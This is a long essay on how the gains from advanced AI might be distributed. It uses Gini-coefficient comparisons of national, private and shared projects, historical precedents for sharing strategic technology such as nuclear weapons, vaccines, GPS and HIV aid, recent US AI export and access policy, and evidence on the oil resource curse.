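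Compensation is a poor substitute for control. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US army seized them after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the tribe has refused because it wants the land. Shareholders in a seized AGI company might similarly receive its market price from the day before the seizure, but lose their votes and everything the AI later earned.

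The legal and physical protections could reinforce each other. Bostrom suggests starting with an ordinary company, adding a treaty when governments are ready to sign, and perhaps giving several countries shared control of the data centres. The treaty would be easiest to get while the United States still needed other countries' chips, money and engineers.

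## How unequal each arrangement would be, and how much sharing would be enough

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one person holds everything. To calculate it, they plot the share of the total held by the poorest tenth of people, the poorest two tenths, and so on. The line is a straight diagonal if everyone holds the same amount, and it falls further below that diagonal as holdings become more unequal. The coefficient is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the line.

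Suppose a tenth of humanity splits all the gains from AI equally. The line stays at zero for the first nine tenths of the population and then rises straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle of size 0.05, so the coefficient is 0.9. In general, if a share *p* of humanity splits everything equally, G = 1 − *p*.

### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom uses the coefficient to challenge the assumption that a government project would include more people than a private one. Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity. If they all had equal stakes in a US project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96.

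For worldwide shareholding, he starts from the Gini coefficient for the world's wealth, about 0.89. Stock ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own about 35 percent of all wealth but 54 percent of publicly traded stock. He therefore guesses that worldwide stock ownership has a Gini coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92, slightly more equal than the US project.

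That guess may be too low. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts the coefficient for stock ownership within the United States alone at well over 0.9, and notes that 42 percent of Americans own no stock. If the American figure were exactly 0.9, the coefficient among those who do own stock would be about 0.83. If stockholders worldwide were that unequal, about a quarter of humanity would have to own stock for worldwide shareholding to be more equal than the US project. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds might bring in that many people, but it isn't obvious that they would.

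### What sharing does to the score

For his US project figure, Bostrom assumes that Americans give nothing to foreigners. The illustrative calculations below, which aren't in his paper, extend his comparison to projects that share.

If the group in control divides a fraction *s* of the gains equally among everyone in the world, itself included, and keeps the rest, then only the part it keeps is unequal. That part is as unequal as before, so G = (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

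| Who holds the gains | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1% of Americans, sharing nothing | 0.9996 |
| All Americans, sharing nothing | 0.96 |
| A tiny altruistic group that gives away 4.2% | 0.96 |
| All Americans, sharing 4% | 0.92 |
| Worldwide shareholders (Bostrom's guess) | 0.90–0.92 |
| All Americans, sharing 6% | 0.90 |
| A tiny altruistic group that gives away 10% | 0.90 |
| MacAskill's joint project | 0.88 at most |
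| A tiny altruistic group that gives away half | 0.50 |

A US project could therefore match worldwide shareholding by giving away 4 to 6 percent of its gains. The company in the Windfall Clause example would do about as well by donating just under a tenth of its profit, if the money went to everyone equally. The figure for MacAskill's project is a rough upper limit. It assumes that every country is in good standing, governments divide their shares equally among their citizens, and outside investors are as unequal as Bostrom guesses.

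The coefficient is a poor measure of capture. If 1 percent of Americans took over the US project, more than 330 million people would lose their whole share in it, but the coefficient would rise by only 0.04. It can hardly rise further because 96 percent of humanity already had no share.

### What the coefficient leaves out

The coefficient doesn't depend on how much a project earns. An international project that earned $1 trillion a year and split it equally would score 0 and give each of 8 billion people $125. A US project that earned $50 trillion and shared 5 percent would score 0.91 and give each foreigner about $312.

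It also leaves out prices. If several companies compete to sell an AI doctor, the price should fall towards the cost of running it. Patients would gain, but the gain wouldn't appear in anyone's dividends. Bostrom counts this in favour of having several companies. He also expects taxes to spread the gains from worldwide shareholding more equally, because governments in many countries would tax the profits and spend the money on people who own no shares. But most of the taxes would go to the host country, so foreigners would benefit less.

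Income is also a poor guide to control. Bostrom notes that three large asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the shareholder votes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, since investors choose who manages their money. But investors with more money have more influence over that choice, while each voter has one vote.

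#### How the shares could drift apart

People who own no stake in AI can still rely on wages. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains why this might change. In the industrial economy, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Labour is scarce, so its pay rises as the economy grows. After AGI, the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machines that can do anything a worker can. Employers could then add machines instead of competing for workers, so growth would no longer necessarily raise wages.

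Income would then depend almost entirely on what people owned. Trammell thinks that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep widening. If one family's holdings grew by 7 percent a year and another's by 5 percent, the ratio between them would grow more than sixfold in a century. Worldwide shareholding might therefore become much more unequal than it was at the start. Trammell thinks only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could prevent this, unless the rich become far more generous.

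Equal stakes could also become unequal if people were free to sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 forum post, gives the example of Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary people received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The post suggests banning such sales. A ban would protect people from bad bargains, but it would also prevent a family from selling its share to pay for an operation.

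### What an American and a foreigner can expect

A share of a project's income is worth less if the project might not pay it as promised. Suppose a project earns $8 trillion a year. Divided equally, that is $1,000 for each person in the world, or about $23,800 for each American if Americans keep it all.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a national project promises 95 percent of the gains to Americans and an equal split of the other 5 percent among everyone in the world. It has an 80 percent chance of delivering the Americans' share and a 50 percent chance of delivering the worldwide share. An altruistic project promises to split all the gains equally among everyone, but it has only a 30 percent chance of doing so and otherwise delivers nothing.

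| | An American can expect | A foreigner can expect |
|---|---|---|
| National project | about $18,100 | $25 |
| Altruistic project | $300 | $300 |

The American and the foreigner can agree on all these chances and still prefer different projects. The foreigner does better with the altruistic project as long as it has more than a 2.5 percent chance of keeping its word. The American does better with the national project as long as the government has more than about a 4 percent chance of paying its own citizens, even if the altruistic project is certain to pay. So learning more about how trustworthy each project is might not settle the argument.

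Worldwide shareholding would divide people differently. An investor in Lagos might expect more from it than an American who owns no shares.

Someone who cared equally about everyone would also have to decide how to compare gains to rich and poor people. The national project pays out more in expectation, about $6.3 trillion against $2.4 trillion, but an extra dollar usually does less for someone who already has many. For an American who earns $60,000, $18,100 is a 30 percent rise. About 700 million people, roughly twice the US population, live on less than $2.15 a day, according to *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026). For them, $300 is a rise of at least 38 percent.

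Countries might avoid the disagreement by making a deal before they know who will win. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose something like insurance, since diminishing returns should make most people willing to give up part of a possible fortune to avoid the risk of getting nothing. But this works best when nobody knows who will build advanced AI. The United States now has good reason to think its own companies will, so it has less reason to make such a deal, and Malawi has little to offer in return.

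### Whether slight generosity would be enough

If the gains were large enough, even a tiny share might give everyone a very good life. In Bostrom's most extreme example, one person ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives 0.1 percent of them, or one galaxy, to the rest of humanity. That galaxy has enough stars to give everyone alive about ten solar systems. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, joking that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, the worst outcome for anyone else is to own a moon in one of his galaxies.

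Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a less exotic case, in which 5 percent of the world's income would be enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. The world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as it was in 2017, which is about six doublings. Income per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. Bostrom and his coauthors think AI could make this growth much faster.

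How much sharing is enough therefore depends on how much the economy grows. In 2017, 5 percent of world income came to about $530 per person, and 0.1 percent came to $11. For 0.1 percent to provide everyone with $40,000, the economy would have to be nearly 3,800 times as large as in 2017. If a US project shared 0.1 percent of such an economy, the global Gini coefficient would still be 0.96, but nobody would need to be poor.

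In a world that rich, Bostrom and colleagues think that whether the people in control shared anything would matter much more than how much they shared. They call minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for very small quantities.

#### Why the gift might not arrive

People who can afford to be generous aren't always generous. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent of the population with cash payments. Extended to the whole world, the cost is about 0.3 percent of world income, or $318 billion a year according to Levitt. The world spends seven times as much on alcohol. Paul Niehaus, one of the economists who made the estimate, told Levitt that people react with excitement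 and horror "that that's all it would take and we're not doing it".

No single donor today can easily pay $318 billion a year, and each can hope that others will pay instead. In the situation Bostrom describes, the owner of 1,000 galaxies could provide for everyone alone, so only one owner needs to be slightly generous. If each owner had a 20 percent chance of being generous, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten would be generous is 89 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single owner. The argument is therefore much stronger if many people own the gains than if one project owns them all.

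Bostrom doesn't rely on the argument himself. The gains might be much smaller, and charities, governments and philanthropists might behave differently after such a huge change. Even if they were generous, other countries couldn't count on it beforehand and might take desperate steps to get a larger share. He thinks owning shares would reassure them more. One reader of his paper rejected the idea of giving the universe to Sam Altman or the US president and hoping for "some scraps".

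Shares might not be a reliable claim on the gains either. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that people who expect to exchange OpenAI shares for galaxies lack imagination, because they assume property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. If those rights don't survive, the Gini coefficient of share ownership would be a poor guide to who ends up with the gains.

#### What a small share can't buy

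Some goods, such as the highest rank, are valuable because other people don't have them, and no amount of growth can give them to everyone. Trammell gives the example of the world's most beautiful beach, whose price quadrillionaires might bid up. If the quadrillionaires became 10,000 times richer and everyone else became 100 times richer, everyone else would be less able to afford the beach than before.

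*Contra AI 2040* argues that years of life might not have diminishing returns either. If people could live for as long as they had energy to run their minds, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The post describes the poorer person as sentenced to die sooner because of how wealth was distributed when AGI arrived. Whether that is a serious injustice depends on how much someone who had already lived for billions of years would gain from billions more. The difference in lifespan is a weak reason to reject a gift that ended poverty, but a better reason to deny that a tiny share would be enough for every purpose.

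### Why power can't be handed out like income

Bostrom and colleagues think that power has diminishing returns too. They argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. They don't cite a survey, but the claim is plausible. It suggests that a guaranteed minimum of power, such as basic rights, would be worth a great deal to most people.

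Power is harder to divide than income. A small share of income buys a proportionate share of goods, but someone with 0.1 percent of the votes usually can't decide anything. Economic growth doesn't make power easier to divide. An economy 1,000 times as large could build 1,000 times as many houses, but there would still be only one decision about whether to switch on a dangerous system.

A person with a small share of the vote can still hold rights, such as the right to refuse medical treatment, but somebody has to be able to enforce them against the people in control. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, with perhaps a billion times the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, and use them to outgrow and dominate everyone else. If it then gave away 0.1 percent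 of these resources, it would still have 999 times as much as all the recipients together, who would have little chance of enforcing any right against it.

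## Whether governments share strategic technology with other countries

How much foreigners would gain from a national project depends largely on how much its government would share with other countries. Sharing a twentieth of the gains would be generous by current standards, because the governments of rich countries give away a much smaller share of national income. They have sometimes been more generous with technology than with money, mostly when they gave up little by sharing it or when sharing helped them against a rival.

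### Britain and the atomic bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, and their government expected to share in the results. At Quebec in August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they agreed to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it.

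On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred Americans from giving any other country, including Britain, information about making nuclear weapons. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreements on nuclear cooperation so secret that most of Congress didn't know about them. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if senators had seen the Quebec agreement.

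Congress also had a recent reason to think sharing was dangerous. In March 1946 British police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada. And the American monopoly seemed worth protecting, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, though it ended up taking four.

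Britain had some bargaining power. In January 1948 it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and let the United States have more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for a limited exchange of information. It also built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Cooperation resumed only in 1958, when Congress allowed the US government to share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves. By then the president's written promise had done Britain little good for twelve years, and Britain needed the help less. The United States had a new reason to want capable partners, because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik the previous October.

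### COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccines have little military use, so they are a better guide to how governments treat a civilian product that everyone wants at once. By mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that high-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's people, had reserved 51 percent of those doses.

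The World Health Organization reported in April 2021 that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had used more than 87 percent of the first 700 million COVID-19 vaccine doses. Low-income countries, with about 9 percent of the world's people, had used 0.2 percent. Almost one in four people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries.

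Many of the same governments had promised to share vaccines and supported COVAX, an international scheme that planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. In March 2021, India restricted exports as infections surged at home, which delayed doses from COVAX's largest expected supplier. In June, when more than half of American adults were already fully vaccinated, the United States promised to donate 500 million doses.

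Few people would blame a government for protecting its own citizens first from a deadly disease, but more people died in low-income countries because vaccines reached them late. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022) that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in those countries if each had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of its people in 2021.

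### GPS

The United States has also let the whole world use a military technology. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the Reagan administration announced that civilian aircraft of every country could use the Global Positioning System (GPS) free of charge once it was ready.

For years the Pentagon kept the more accurate GPS signal for itself and deliberately blurred the civilian one, so that a civilian receiver might be wrong by 100 metres. President Clinton ended the blurring on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became accurate to about 20 metres. By then ground stations were broadcasting corrections that undid much of the blurring, American manufacturers wanted to sell more receivers, and Europe was planning its own system. The armed forces had also learned to deny the civilian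 signal in a chosen region, so they could share it without losing control of it.

GPS is unusually easy to share because another user costs nothing. A satellite broadcasts the same signal however many phones receive it. Even so, other governments didn't want to depend on a service that the United States could switch off, and Russia, China and the European Union all run their own systems.

### HIV treatment and foreign aid

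Sharing medicine costs money for every patient. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on HIV, mostly in Africa, where he said only 50,000 people were getting the drugs they needed. By 2024 the programme, known as PEPFAR, was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people, and the State Department credited it with saving about 25 million lives. Bush presented it as a work of mercy, and Americans got little from it except goodwill and perhaps more stable partners. It was also affordable, since he said the price of a year's treatment had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. The price fell largely because Indian companies had begun selling generic versions.

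On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days. Officials soon issued a waiver for HIV treatment, but many clinics had already closed or dismissed staff, and much prevention work stopped. In July Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid, though senators had first removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad. In September the State Department published a plan to move the cost gradually to the recipients' governments. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, had estimated that a permanent end to American funding could lead to 4 million more deaths by 2029.

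The United States kept up an expensive programme for foreigners for more than two decades, under presidents of both parties. That is strong evidence that a government sometimes does more for foreigners than its interests require. But the patients could not hold the government to its commitment, and a new president could interrupt their treatment within days.

Total foreign aid is much smaller than most of the amounts that writers on AI use to illustrate sharing. In 2024, the last year before the largest American cuts, the rich countries in the OECD's donor group gave 0.33 percent of their combined national income. The United States gave 0.22 percent. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. Donor countries spent about an eighth of the total at home, on housing and feeding refugees. The OECD expected aid to fall by a further 9 to 17 percent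 in 2025.

If an American AI project earned $8 trillion a year and the government shared it at the 2024 rate of 0.22 percent, foreigners would get $17.6 billion, or about $2.30 each. If the money went only to the 700 million poorest people, they would get $25 each. The rate is still higher than the 0.1 percent in Bostrom's example of slight generosity, so the record gives some support to his idea that people in control would share something. But the world economy would have to be about 1,700 times as large as in 2017 for 0.22 percent of it to give everyone $40,000 a year.

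### Why governments share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the reasons for sharing AI's benefits into three groups. People may want to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries develop and regulate AI for themselves, or to advance a leading state's geopolitical aims. The geopolitical aims include both safety and influence, which lead to rather different behaviour. Each motive implies something about who would benefit and how long the sharing would last:

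| Motive | Who should benefit first | What they should get | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | The poorest countries | Money, services, internet connections | Donors losing interest |
| Self-determination | Countries without an AI industry | Chips, data and training | Success, or fear of new competitors |
| Safety | Any country that could cause harm, even a rival | Protective tools, and rewards for following rules | A country breaking the rules |
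| Influence | Countries that a rival is courting | Products that the supplier can withdraw | The rival giving up |

PEPFAR mostly fits the growth motive, broadly understood as helping people in poor countries. The original Intelsat fits the influence motive, since the United States wanted to outdo the Soviet Union. Dennis and colleagues cite data on objects in orbit as an example of the safety motive. The United States shares this data even with China because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites.

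Sharing AI with other countries might also do harm. Giving a lagging country better AI could encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A leading state could threaten to cut off the benefits to win concessions. And a country that plans around promised benefits may end up worse off if those benefits don't arrive, which is roughly what happened to clinics that had relied on PEPFAR, the US global HIV/AIDS program.

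### What the United States does with AI

American policy on AI in 2025 and 2026 looks most like the pursuit of influence. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, says it aims to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI.

Each package combines chips, data tools, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a proposal has a stronger case if American involvement could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology. A country that China ignores is therefore a less attractive target, however much it needs the help. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that on 16 November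 2026 the department selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms including Microsoft and IBM.

The companies get faster review of export licences and help finding federal finance. The same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration would name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Republic World's *Trump Administration to Name NVIDIA, Microsoft Among Over Two Dozen AI* describes nearly identical benefits for the champions, so the two may be the same programme under different names.

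These are sales, and some might have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. For comparison, the State Department's 2024 partnership to spread AI in developing countries pledged $100 million.

#### Chips

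The largest recent deal is with Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world. In November the United States agreed to let it import up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Up to 200,000 of the chips are for data centres that American companies will operate, so Qatar will host more computing power than its own national company controls.

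Governments sometimes restrict partner countries' access to strategic technology. On 15 November, Singapore attended a ceremony in San Francisco where the United States and several allies pledged to protect AI supply chains together, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The next day, the US government released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the same requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they ship.

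The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. But the same rule abolishes a broader one from January 2025, which was never enforced and would have required licences for chips worldwide. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it also removes the control on exporting model weights. For most countries, the formal rules are now looser than the Biden administration intended.

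#### Frontier models

The US government can still cut off foreign access to a model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government appeared to be worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards to find software flaws, though other public models could find the same flaws.

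Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the settlement covered only those two models, so the government might issue a similar order for another model.

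In September, Britain faced limits on its access to American AI models, as it had with American nuclear research in 1946. Its AI Security Institute normally tests leading models before their release, but when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the company gave access only to American organisations. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who explained the policy partly by saying "Because they're American companies".

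The British Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. By 11 October the White House had withdrawn its request, The Straits Times reports in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

These restrictions lasted weeks, compared with twelve years for the atomic bomb. Anthropic had released Fable to customers worldwide only days before the order, and it wanted to restore their access. This supports the argument that private companies resist being cut off from their foreign customers. But the order also shows that an altruistic project can't share what its own government forbids, whatever it has promised the rest of humanity.

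### Chinese models that anyone can download

Foreigners who lose access to an American model can often use a Chinese one. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use because one developer may download the same model many times.

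Figures on what developers build are more informative. A South Korean think tank examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3 percent of them were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2 percent in 2023, and 35.9 percent on American models. *Global Times*, which published the article, is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the result, but the study is South Korean. South Korea is also an American ally with AI companies of its own, so it isn't only poor countries with few alternatives that use Chinese models.

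The Chinese companies that release open models want developers to adopt them, and the Chinese government has found that adoption useful. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that an institution that can spread Chinese models can also ration them. China's planning ministry has tied the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and the country's standards body is drafting rules on how companies release them.

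Open weights give foreign users more security than a subscription does, because China can't recall a model that a hospital in Nairobi has already downloaded. Foreign users can also modify the model, but they still need chips to run it, and China could withhold the next model. Releasing weights makes most sense for companies that are behind and need to attract users. If a Chinese company took the lead, it might prefer to charge for access, and its government might prefer to restrict access.

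Competition has therefore given foreigners access to American and Chinese AI without either government having to be generous. The American export programme is partly a response to Chinese models, and each country has to make its AI attractive as long as the other remains a close competitor.

### If the lead might last

None of these technologies gave its owner a permanent advantage. The atomic bomb seemed most likely to, and the United States kept it even from Britain. But in June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities, and that the United States give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime.

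A runaway AI lead differs from these precedents in ways that mostly make sharing less likely. Britain regained access to American nuclear designs after building its own weapons, but a country whose rival has automated AI research might never catch up enough to be worth cooperating with. The United States could send spare vaccine doses abroad once Americans were vaccinated, but a government that is ahead in AI can always find another use for more computing power.

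Rivalry would also fade as a motive for sharing if one country clearly won. American aid fell from 0.21 percent of national income in 1990 to 0.09 percent in 1997, after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States improved civilian GPS in 2000 and began the AIDS program PEPFAR in 2003, when it still had no comparable rival. A country that has won can still be generous, though its generosity may depend more on who is president.

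The best reason for optimism is that sharing may cost little. If advanced AI made medicines or lessons almost free to produce, giving them to another billion people might be nearly as cheap as letting them use GPS. A government could do so without sharing the systems that made its lead possible. If a national project had a lasting lead, foreigners should probably expect at most cheap and useful products that the government could withdraw, perhaps arriving some years after its own citizens had them.

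Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits even with its competitors, to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. The United States would give up little by making this offer, but other countries would find it hard to believe because by then they would have no way to make a later president honour it.

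## Whether citizens benefit from what their own government controls

Even a government that keeps the gains at home may not share them with its citizens, because a ruling group or the project's own staff might take them. No government yet gets most of its income from AI, so the best evidence comes from oil, which also gives governments money they don't have to raise from their citizens.

### What oil income does to governments

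In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for income and several other differences, he estimated that oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's would lower a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by about 1.5 points. He suggested that rulers with oil money could keep taxes low, so people demanded less say in government, and could also afford more police and soldiers.

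But countries with oil differ from others in ways that are hard to allow for. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark reveals little about how oil affected its government. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

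Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the same data do show harm, but only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil in developing countries and kept a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalised the oil, and dictators who had it became less likely to give way to democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm began when states took control of the income, which counts against a national AI project. However, oil prices also soared in the 1970s, so it is hard to tell how much of the change ownership caused.

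Brazilian towns provide a cleaner test, because the federal government pays them more once their population passes certain thresholds. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues compared towns just above and just below these thresholds in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013). They estimated that 10 percent more federal money raised the share of towns where auditors found corruption by about 6 percentage points and attracted less educated candidates for mayor. In a study of offshore oil royalties published the same year, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that towns with more oil money reported spending much more on housing, schools and health, but residents' living conditions hardly improved. All these towns held elections, so elections alone did not ensure that residents benefited from the extra money.

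Good institutions may make the difference. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik studied growth in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They estimated the effect of natural resources on yearly growth, in percentage points, as

(−14.34 + 15.40*q*) × *R*

where *R* is raw-material exports as a share of national income and *q* is the quality of institutions, from 0 to 1. The measure of quality covers things like corruption and the rule of law. For a country with *q* = 0.5, raising *R* from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce growth by about 0.66 points a year. The harm disappears once *q* reaches 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries managed. But the ratings of institutions date from the 1980s, so some countries may have had good institutions because they had grown, and not the reverse.

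### Norway, Alaska and Equatorial Guinea

Norway had a parliament by 1814 and votes for both men and women by 1913, before Phillips Petroleum struck oil off its coast in 1969. The state now taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns two-thirds of the largest, Equinor. It puts its net oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. Under a guideline, governments should spend no more from the fund than its expected real return, about 3 percent of its value in an average year, and parliament has to approve the spending.

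In 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Norwegians benefit through hospitals, pensions and lower taxes rather than direct payments, and anyone can look up which companies the fund invests in. A parliamentary majority could abandon the guideline at any time, but voters would see it happen.

Alaska shares its mineral wealth by paying residents directly. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived in the state since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers. Since then, the state has paid all eligible residents equal shares, starting with $1,000 each.

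Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature must approve the money each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled since then. Alaskans could still vote, but many of their representatives preferred to spend the money on public services.

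Teodoro Obiang had ruled Equatorial Guinea for 16 years when American companies found a large offshore oil field there in 1995. Income per person became one of the highest in Africa, yet a 2006 survey found 77 percent of people living in poverty. In 2004, a US Senate inquiry reported that the government, its officials and Obiang's family held as much as $700 million at one bank in Washington. The US Justice Department later said that Obiang's son, a minister with an official salary of less than $100,000, had amassed more than $300 million.

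These outcomes differ mainly because of the institutions each place had before the oil money arrived. Norway had a parliament, courts and a civil service that could overrule or refuse a minister, and Alaska was subject to federal courts, but nobody in Equatorial Guinea could stop President Obiang. The design of the fund can't explain much of the difference, because Equatorial Guinea has a "Fund for Future Generations" too.

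Strong institutions don't always survive, though. Venezuela had held competitive elections since 1958 when it elected Hugo Chávez in 1998. He moved billions of dollars of oil money into funds outside the regular budget while weakening the courts and legislature. Botswana did well with much younger institutions. It found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and its elected governments spent much of the income on roads and schools.

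The United States would begin a national AI project with older institutions than Norway had when it found oil in 1969, which is a good reason to expect Americans to get some benefit from the project. But Norway's government still needed its citizens after the discovery, and a government with advanced AI might not need its citizens.

### Overseeing a secret project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, but most of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb because he needed more funding. He told four senators in June. That made seven of the 531 members of Congress, and they agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues.

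Harry Truman nearly found out about the Manhattan Project on his own. In 1943 he chaired a Senate committee that looked for waste in war spending, and its staff asked about an enormous plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. A letter Truman wrote that summer shows he had heard that the plant was for a secret weapon, but nobody briefed him during his 82 days as vice president. Stimson mentioned the project to him on 12 April 1945, a few hours after Roosevelt's death, and gave him a full account on 25 April, less than 12 weeks before the first atomic test.

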